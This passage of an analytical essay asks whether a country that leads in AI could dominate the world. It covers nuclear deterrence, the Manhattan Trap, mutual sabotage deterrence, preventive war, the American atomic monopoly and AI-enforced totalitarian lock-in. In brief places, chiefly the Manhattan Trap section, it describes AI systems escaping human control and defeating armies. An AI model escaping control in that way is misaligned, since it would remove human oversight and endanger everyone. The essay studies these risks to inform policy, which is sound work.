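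But an alliance might not hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresee this may not want to join. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could overcome this worry. It also thinks a single country would not face the problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

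Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, could not produce advanced chips for long without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cutting off trade might at first reduce its output to a third of its previous level. Forethought finds this objection unconvincing because an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly, and a country that could withstand cutting off trade could probably negotiate favourable terms instead.

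It takes the spread of technology much more seriously. The leader has to invent things, while followers can copy them, which is much of why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI would make this worse for the leader in one respect. The leader would have plenty of AI to do design and management, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries. American companies would earn the most by, for example, having their AI direct German workers who build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

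So the quickest way to get rich from AI also spreads it the fastest. To keep its advantage, a leading country's government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Forethought thinks that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying, but it is unsure whether any country would. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

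A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would largely stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could get near them. This is plausible for research that stays inside a data centre, but customers can still take apart a robot or a phone to learn how it works. Economic growth on this scale means selling many such products, at home if not abroad.

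### AI against nuclear deterrence

A country with 90% of world output might still be unable to make a nuclear-armed country obey. Nuclear weapons let a weak country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. If enough of the weak country's weapons would survive any attack, it has what strategists call a secure second strike, and invading it becomes extremely dangerous.

The political scientist James Fearon concludes in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not enable a country to take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's and thousands fewer warheads. Yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to force it to stop developing nuclear weapons.

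Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees, as do Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile launchers, intercept missiles that survived a first strike, or disable the command systems that would order their launch. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

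The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because the Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic helped them. The Aztecs also had no way to destroy Spanish cities. A closer comparison would be an invader fighting a country that could retaliate against the invader's own population.

Fearon has an answer to each of the three threats:

| What AI would have to do | How a nuclear-armed country could respond |
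|---|---|
| Find and destroy hidden weapons | Add decoys, move submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal, or hide weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's country |
| Stop missiles in flight | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, overwhelm the defence with decoys, or deliver bombs by smuggling or underwater drone |
| Disable command systems | Disconnect them from outside networks, use strong encryption with codes on paper, or program missiles before launch |

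Fearon accepts that these responses could bring new dangers and great expense, but they don't require the defender to have AGI. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that missile defences can't stop. Fearon also points out that traffickers smuggle huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, so a government could probably smuggle in a small bomb.

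His other main point is that an attacker would have to be almost certain of success. Suppose a country hides its weapons in 100 places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying the weapons in each. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is only 37%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% at each site. Similarly, a missile defence with a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 warheads would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all, and a single warhead that got through could destroy a city. Nobody could rehearse such an attack at full scale, so even a superintelligence would have trouble showing that its estimate of the odds was right.

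The calculation is weaker against a cyberattack, because a single flaw in a shared command system might disable weapons at many sites at once, so the chances at each site would not be independent. Fearon replies that such an attack would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. This assumes that the defender has properly isolated its systems and that no insider can be made to help the attacker. Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be far from the biggest problem.

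A defender would need years to build decoys, new submarines and hidden bombs, and an attacker with five years of extra progress might have new sensors before the defender was ready. But the attacker would also need great numbers of sensors, interceptors and missiles, and people or machines able to use them together, while the defender already has some protection. A lead of months is unlikely to be enough. The threat would be more serious if the lead were many years and backed by most of the world's industry, although even then smuggled weapons would be hard to rule out.

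According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If AGI threatens deterrence, it will endanger international security no matter who wins, partly because a country that fears losing its deterrent may act before that happens.

Even if nuclear deterrence survived, the winner would still have many ways to use its lead. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear threat is hard to believe when a country's survival is not at stake. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over the side with the better army. He expects AGI to make a difference in fights over territory that matters less to the defender, such as a Chinese attempt to disable American forces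 early in an attack on Taiwan. A country would also be unlikely to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy had outgrown its own. A leader in AI could therefore become much more powerful than any country today and still fall short of the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition.

### Turning superiority into obedience

Fearon agrees with Bauschard that even a brilliant new weapon needs factories. He adds that an army has to make thousands of small decisions about how to use it, and that people within the army will disagree about many of them. He suspects that the country that gains the most militarily will be the one that uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, and that its success in doing so will depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

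Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view of AI in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, a country a few months behind in models will usually have time to catch up before the leader has reorganised its economy and army around the latest model.

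Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software needs no factory and an AI that finds a weakness can use it within minutes. A short lead could matter more in cyberspace than anywhere else. An attack might do great damage to a rival's networks, but that alone would not give the attacker control of the rival's territory or government. Fearon adds that generals on both sides may be less willing to start a complicated operation if they are unsure whether the enemy has broken into their systems. If only one side has to worry about this, the other loses that reason for restraint.

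Mateusz doubts that a country with overwhelming superiority would automatically be able to make others do what it wanted. His examples include Vietnam, Iraq, Afghanistan and North Sentinel Island. American forces took Baghdad within weeks in 2003, but then spent years fighting insurgents and could not shape the country as they had planned. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan after two decades of war against a vastly richer opponent. North Sentinel belongs to India, but its people drive visitors away with bows and arrows, and India leaves them alone.

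India could easily conquer the island but has no wish to, so that case is weak evidence about a government determined to dominate. The United States did want to decide who governed Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but was not willing to do whatever that took. To control a hostile population, it had to recruit, pay and keep alive soldiers, informants and officials, and voters at home grew tired of the casualties and expense.

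AI might change this. A government would not need to persuade machines to watch a whole population and enforce its orders, and it would lose little support if the machines were destroyed. A winner with millions of obedient robots could perhaps occupy countries that past armies could not. But it would first need to build the robots and get them into those countries, and a nuclear-armed country could retaliate.

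## Sabotage and war before anyone has won

A country that led in AI would need months or years to turn its lead into power over other countries. In that time, its rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or go to war. So anyone who thinks a country must race because the winner will dominate the world also has to explain why other countries would let that happen.

### The Manhattan Trap

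In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the two assumptions behind the case for racing should expect a race to end badly. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both for the sake of argument, and contend that these assumptions also make war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home more likely.

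If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, an American project to build it would threaten the survival of China and Russia. They might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and gamble that the United States would not reply with nuclear weapons. They would have to attack before the project succeeded, because a decisive American advantage would leave them unable to deter the United States afterwards. A milder option is to steal the technology, which would let rivals keep pace and deny the leader a lasting advantage. The leader could prevent this with good enough security, but rivals would then have no option left except force.

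Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might hide its project, but that would be hard because the project would need vast amounts of electricity, chips and staff. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

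The last of these complicates Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States build "a healthy lead" and use part of it to work on alignment. A lead long enough for that might also convince China that it was about to lose. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war.

Loss of control would be worse under the racers' assumptions because an escaped system could defeat any army. It would also be more likely because, as Scott Alexander and Katzke and Futerman argue, a leap fast enough to be decisive would leave little time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, which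 would make a coup much easier.

These dangers are in some tension, because the leap has to be sudden to be decisive, but a rival needs warning to attack in time. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the data centres will be visible long before the leap. But the rival would then be risking war over a forecast, which governments find much harder than reacting to something that has already happened.

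### Why restraint might still be possible

Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in the RAND model. The table shows what one country gets in their example.

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races, so it should hold back if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

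The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone. That payoff is low because the lone racer is expected to face war, loss of control and a possible coup. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. As in the RAND model, a government that expects alignment to be easy is more likely to see the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

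In another of their examples, a government decides to race even though it takes the dangers seriously. It believes there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government does not. It considers an escape and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision.

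Arms control treaties are rare partly because inspectors may learn too much about a country's other forces. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable in a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. That seems optimistic now, because the American companies closest to superintelligence are working toward it by selling one general-purpose model and using it to help build the next. A treaty could still limit the largest training runs, but it would affect businesses that both countries rely on.

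### If only one side believes in decisive AI

Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments understand what is at stake. If the leader believes that superintelligence would be decisive and its rival does not, the rival has little reason to attack. They reply that the leader then has little reason to race. This is only partly right, because the leader might fear that its rival will change its mind, or might want the advantage anyway. Racing would still risk loss of control and a coup, since those dangers depend on what the technology can do, not on what the rival believes. It might also convince the rival that superintelligence is worth racing for. So the warning against racing still holds, though the danger of war is smaller. The case for a treaty is weakened more, because a sceptical rival would see a limit on AI as an attempt to hold back its economy.

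The reverse case is more dangerous. American companies might go on improving commercial models with no thought of world domination, while Chinese leaders saw this as a threat to their survival. If China then attacked, Americans would consider it unprovoked. They would not have offered restraint beforehand, because they would not have known China wanted it. One side's belief that it is in danger is therefore enough to cause a war, even though a trust dilemma requires both sides to see the danger.

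The first case currently seems closer to the truth. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Their doubt may be keeping the peace for now, but that could change quickly.

This makes it hard to know what to tell governments. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether to inform policymakers about powerful AI or mostly avoid the subject, since belief in it could make war more likely. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same problem. It says the best outcomes involve an American government that is fully alert to AGI, but the worst outcomes are close to those. Much may depend on which part of the message governments hear. A government that hears only that AI will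 be decisive has a reason to race or attack. If it also hears that the winner may lose control, it has a reason to hold back, and so does its rival.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to interfere with a bid for superintelligence, but they hope the threat of interference can create stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state watches the others' AI projects and threatens to disable any that could give its owner dominance. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. The paper presents MAIM both as likely to happen anyway and as something governments should strengthen.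 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, but says it is unclear how stable they would be.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including knowing who attacked and being able to strike back, and find that AI lacks, or may lack, most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that this is the wrong comparison because MAIM stops a project before completion rather than punishing an attack afterwards, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Sabotage can do that even if nobody knows who did it.

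That is a fair answer on those two features, but MAIM still requires that states see what their rivals are doing, that both sides recognise when a project has gone too far, and that attacks work without starting a larger war.

### Seeing a project and drawing a line

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can already see enough, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground and security at most AI companies is lax. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show how capable its models are. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis points out that even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that it may become much more capable after its main training ends. A foreign government has to guess at both with less information than the developers have.

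Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. Spying could partly solve this problem. A state that knew roughly what its rival was doing might secure limited inspections, then use what it learned to ask for more.

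Hendrycks proposes drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems that do AI research without people. Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. He also expects AI to take over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before illustrates the difficulty, since no single day in that year would have been an obvious moment for China to act.

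Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give AI researchers months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to intervene. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has suggested that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is easier to recognise as hostile than a slightly more automated research department.

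Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor that line much more easily, but countries would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that better inspections could support earlier lines. They and Abecassis mainly disagree about whether making threats now, while the line is vague and late, would lead to those inspections or to a war.

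### Attacks that work without starting a war

According to Abecassis, the computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips would be harder to destroy in one attack, because they differ in design and belong to many organisations. If China still managed to destroy 11% of American compute, a nine-to-one American advantage would shrink to eight to one. To eliminate the advantage, China would have to destroy eight ninths of American chips.

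In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. Two exercises are a small sample, and sabotaging a few critical suppliers might do more damage than this evidence suggests. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an attack would stop a determined state for good.

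However, a delay could be enough for a more limited aim. If China were eight months behind, an attack that set American developers back six months would remove most of their lead in models. China might then feel safe even though American development continued. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage alone would force a racing state to spend resources on protection, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. But developers would not necessarily use the delay to work on safety, and one that had just lost a data centre might well take more risks to catch up.

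Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a country can also deter the sabotage. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be far more provocative. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage is empty. The United States could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres, though Wildeford and Delaney admit this would be risky too.

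In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles. Avi Parrack wanted American companies to use a slowdown to improve their security, which makes sense if the aim is to protect their lead. But anyone who wants MAIM to work should want projects to stay somewhat vulnerable. Delaney says this would mean building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that a rival could attack them with less loss of life, and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. An American government seems very unlikely to ask its companies to stay vulnerable to Chinese hackers, especially since weak security also helps anyone else who wants to steal a model.

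Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM is right as a forecast. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one person's guesses, but both results matter to anyone who hopes that MAIM will keep the peace.

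### Preventive war between nuclear powers

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make AGI a cause of such a war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Clark sums up their answer as saying that AGI could lead to preventive war if people believe in powerful AI. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

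A simple calculation shows how much belief matters. Suppose a government thinks that nuclear war and domination by its rival would be equally bad. Let *b* be the chance that the rival's project would lead to domination, *e* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *w* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. Attacking is then worthwhile only if

*b* × *e* > *w*.

If *b* is 70% and *e* is 50%, the government might attack even if it saw a one in three chance of nuclear war. If *b* is only 10%, it would attack only if that chance were below 5%.

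Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect a low *b*, a low *e* and a high *w*. Policymakers have never seen superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule war out. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power, and a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. *b* might then jump from 10% to 70% within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate.

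In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that fell behind in the race regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But the game was about radically transformative AI, so it assumed *b*. It is therefore better evidence of what believers might do than of how many leaders will believe.

Attacks on data centres are also easier to imagine than they were. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that governments regarded missile strikes on them as unacceptable, but in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether China would attack data centres in Virginia. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes suggests that if China came close to AGI first, the United States should itself consider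 attacking the data centres China was using, perhaps even before China succeeded.

### Faster crises and Taiwan

A race could lead to war even if no government planned one. Missiles and planes are easy to count, but nobody can measure precisely how much a rival's AI would help it in battle. Rendall and colleagues argue that each side might therefore expect to win. A government might even enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its forces. James Fearon thought such doubts could make generals more cautious, which is plausible while they are planning an offensive. In a crisis, however, fear of losing their weapons to a first strike might make them fire sooner, even if the fear were unfounded.

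Racing would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave people less time to decide. A weaker nuclear state that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system for automating a launch. Several countries have given assurances that humans will stay in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them in control. AI might miss something a person would grasp intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate it. They acknowledge that AI could also help to monitor arms agreements and might be less prone to emotion and misperception than people. These dangers don't require superintelligence, so they should worry even people who think a decisive advantage is fantasy.

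These dangers are most likely to combine in Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States might defend it, and its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Export controls may make the problem worse, because the less access China has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it would lose if a war stopped their production, while American developers would lose much of their supply. But their existing data centres would keep running, so China could slow the growth of the American lead in compute this way but not erase the lead.

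A war over Taiwan would also remove much of the reluctance to attack AI projects directly. As Delaney notes, strikes on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if it were already fighting China. A war that started over a long-standing dispute could then spread to AI projects. This seems considerably more likely than a surprise attack on a rival's data centres in peacetime.

Some RAND researchers would try to lower the stakes instead of relying on threats. Mazarr favours mutual restraint and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an enemy whose military AI is improving quickly, whoever reaches AGI first. A country that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to start a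 war to prevent that lead. But if the United States protected its industry while still trying to pull ahead, China might see the defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

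## Whether the winner's dominance would last

A country might survive these dangers with decisive power and later lose it. A lead can disappear within months. Dominance means that a country can get its way against all the others, but only while its advantage lasts. Lock-in means that one set of values or rulers stays in place for a very long time, perhaps many thousands of years. Rome dominated the Mediterranean for centuries but did not achieve lock-in.

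The argument for racing is much stronger if the winner's dominance would be permanent. In the inequality *p* × *R* > *q* × *C*, *R* is how much worse a rival's dominance would be than an American win, which depends on how long the rival would dominate. Loss of control (*C*) would probably be permanent. Someone who expects a rival to dominate for thirty years and then decline should therefore usually consider the rival's win the smaller danger, and accept much less risk of losing control to prevent it than someone who expects permanent dominance.

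### How earlier advantages ended

Rivals usually catch up by imitation, and spying helps them do it faster. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union plans for the atomic bomb, which were a key factor in Soviet progress, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex. Other powers also tend to join forces against a state that tries to dominate them. A coalition destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" less than 13 years after it began.

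A regime that no enemy can defeat may still change when its leader dies. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy. People's beliefs can change too. In 1991 the Soviet Communist Party lost power although the country still had a huge army and thousands of nuclear weapons, partly because few people, even among its own officials, would fight for it.

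In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. If they were unlucky, a future regime could learn from their mistakes and last much longer.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest modern precedent for a decisive lead in technology is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. It lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the US government's science advisers warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence and military planners, so a leader may not know that its lead is about to end.

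The United States had the only atomic bombs, but for most of this period it could not have done much with them. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the monopoly, puts the arsenal at two warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. Each bomb took a crew of 39 nearly two days to assemble, and the available crews could prepare only two bombs a day. When Strategic Air Command simulated an attack late in 1948, no crew hit its target.

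The Soviet Union had 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month, while Western forces had about ten to meet an attack in Europe. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or perhaps as little as two. They expected to retreat to Britain and Suez, bomb Soviet industry for a long time, and then raise an army to retake the continent. If the United States had gone to war to exploit its atomic monopoly, it might therefore have lost the countries it wanted to protect.

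The bomb made Stalin cautious. He dropped his demand for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and did not press his claims on the Turkish Straits. In June 1948 he nevertheless blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, because he saw the creation of a West German state as a greater danger than a confrontation. But his forces did not seriously interfere with the airlift that supplied the city, and he eventually accepted defeat. There is little direct evidence that he weighed an American nuclear attack when he made these decisions, though Soviet leaders feared one in general. The American nuclear monopoly seems to have limited how far he would go, without making him give up what he considered vital.

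American restraint also mattered. The idea of striking the Soviet Union before it could attack became widespread after the war, but Gentile, a military historian, notes that it went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first. A more ruthless government might have tried to use its growing arsenal in 1949. The American case is therefore weaker evidence about what a different winner would do, and it is only one case.

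### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb in exchange for a system that would stop anyone else from building one. A government report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and other bomb material and run every dangerous plant. The report argued that inspections alone would not be enough. Under the plan, the United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

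Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He wanted certain punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets early and then backed out, having given up little. The Soviet Union, in turn, wanted the United States to take the first big risk. It proposed a ban on atomic weapons, under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the two countries would discuss how to check compliance only after that.

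In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. A Soviet diplomat had told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. *American Scientist* quotes the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as calling the plan "a veiled monopoly for the United States". A better plan might also have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for failure, including deep mistrust and conflicts elsewhere. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* adds that news of Soviet spying made it politically harder for Truman to trade the bomb for Stalin's promise not to build one.

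A leader may struggle to make a temporary lead permanent by treaty, because a follower that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to give up that chance. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein assume much the same about China today.

The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect guide to AI, partly because atomic bombs could not design better bombs or help govern a conquered country. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. But private companies develop AI around the world and much of the science is public, so a monopoly on AI should be harder to keep. A lead in AI could therefore be worth more than the American lead in 1945 but easier to lose.

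### Why AI knowledge is hard to keep

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about the methods, but the release still revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Rivals can also copy finished models, and they would presumably spy more in a serious race.

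Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead in AI products would last. A telephone network is hard to challenge because each new user makes it more valuable to all the others, which economists call a network effect. AI products have few such effects, so customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. They acknowledge good arguments on both sides about whether companies will find other ways to protect their position. This argument applies much more to commercial dominance than to military dominance, which does not depend on keeping customers.

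Arbel and Tokson's best counterexamples are stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Leaders have kept both advantages for decades because imitators need huge investment and practical skill that nobody can learn from a paper. Their contrast between these industries and AI is incomplete, because AI runs on chips that those machines make. A rival could learn every American algorithm and still have too little compute to use them on the same scale. Hardware is therefore a more plausible basis for a long lead than secret methods, and Arbel and Tokson agree that a sustainable American lead would probably depend on chips, data centres and power.

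They think self-improving AI might be an exception, but only if its growth were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Without exponential growth, the follower would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

They conclude that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research and watching it continually, or threatening it with annihilation. They present this as a reason to drop the idea of a race. But a government that feared losing permanently could treat these options as a plan, so it matters whether dominance would last even after such a victory.

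### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

Totalitarianism is an extreme form of autocracy in which the state forces everyone into complete obedience. Stable totalitarianism would be a totalitarian regime that lasted for centuries or longer. In the part of his chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan identified succession and outside rivals as such a regime's weak points, and argued that they make each other worse.

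A regime outlives its leader only if the next leader still believes in it. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may destroy their faith in the regime. If it keeps them isolated, they are more likely to stay loyal, but the country falls behind. North Korea illustrates the second choice. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed on power twice, but the country is far poorer than South Korea.

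A world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no rival to fall behind and its people would have no freer country to envy. Caplan therefore thought the main political danger was movement towards world government. He thought the main technological danger was anything that helped to solve the problem of succession.

He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe might become the excuse for such a government. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* shares the concern, but considers it a difficult trade-off because the world may need strong institutions to control dangerous technologies. The same trade-off applies to proposals for slowing AI. An authority that owned all advanced chips and could punish any country, with no country able to veto the punishment, would be much closer to a world government than inspectors who check large data centres under an agreement between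 two armed countries.

### How AI could remove the weak points

According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes have ended through war, resistance or succession, and advanced AI might help a ruler overcome all three. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed account. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though it doesn't say that anyone will build such an institution.

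**Goals that do not change.** A written constitution can survive for centuries while its meaning shifts, because new judges interpret it. A regime could instead store AI systems that understood its founders' intentions in detail, and consult them whenever a dispute arose. Digital copies need not wear out. Suppose a regime keeps three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, and always follows the majority. At least two copies must then go wrong at the same point, so if errors are independent the chance of a lasting mistake there is about

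3 × (1/1,000,000)²,

or three in a trillion. Regular checks could repair a damaged copy before another one failed.

Human officials retire and die, and their replacements grew up in a different world. An AI official could stay in its post indefinitely. If it picked up new values from experience, the regime could compare it with the stored original and reset it. A dictator's death would matter much less, because the AI could continue his plans.

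**Automatic enforcement.** Soldiers, police and informants can refuse orders or change sides, but the machines that replaced them would not. AI could also detect any attempt to build a rival AI, so rivals could not catch up by imitation or spying. People might still change their beliefs, but this would no longer lead to mutiny.

A group of democracies, as well as a tyrant, could cause lock-in by setting up AI systems to enforce a constitution that nobody could amend. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists institutions enforced by AGI among several mechanisms that could have extremely persistent effects. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop them within our lifetimes, although he isn't very confident that they will.

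### How stable a regime would have to be

If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of falling | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
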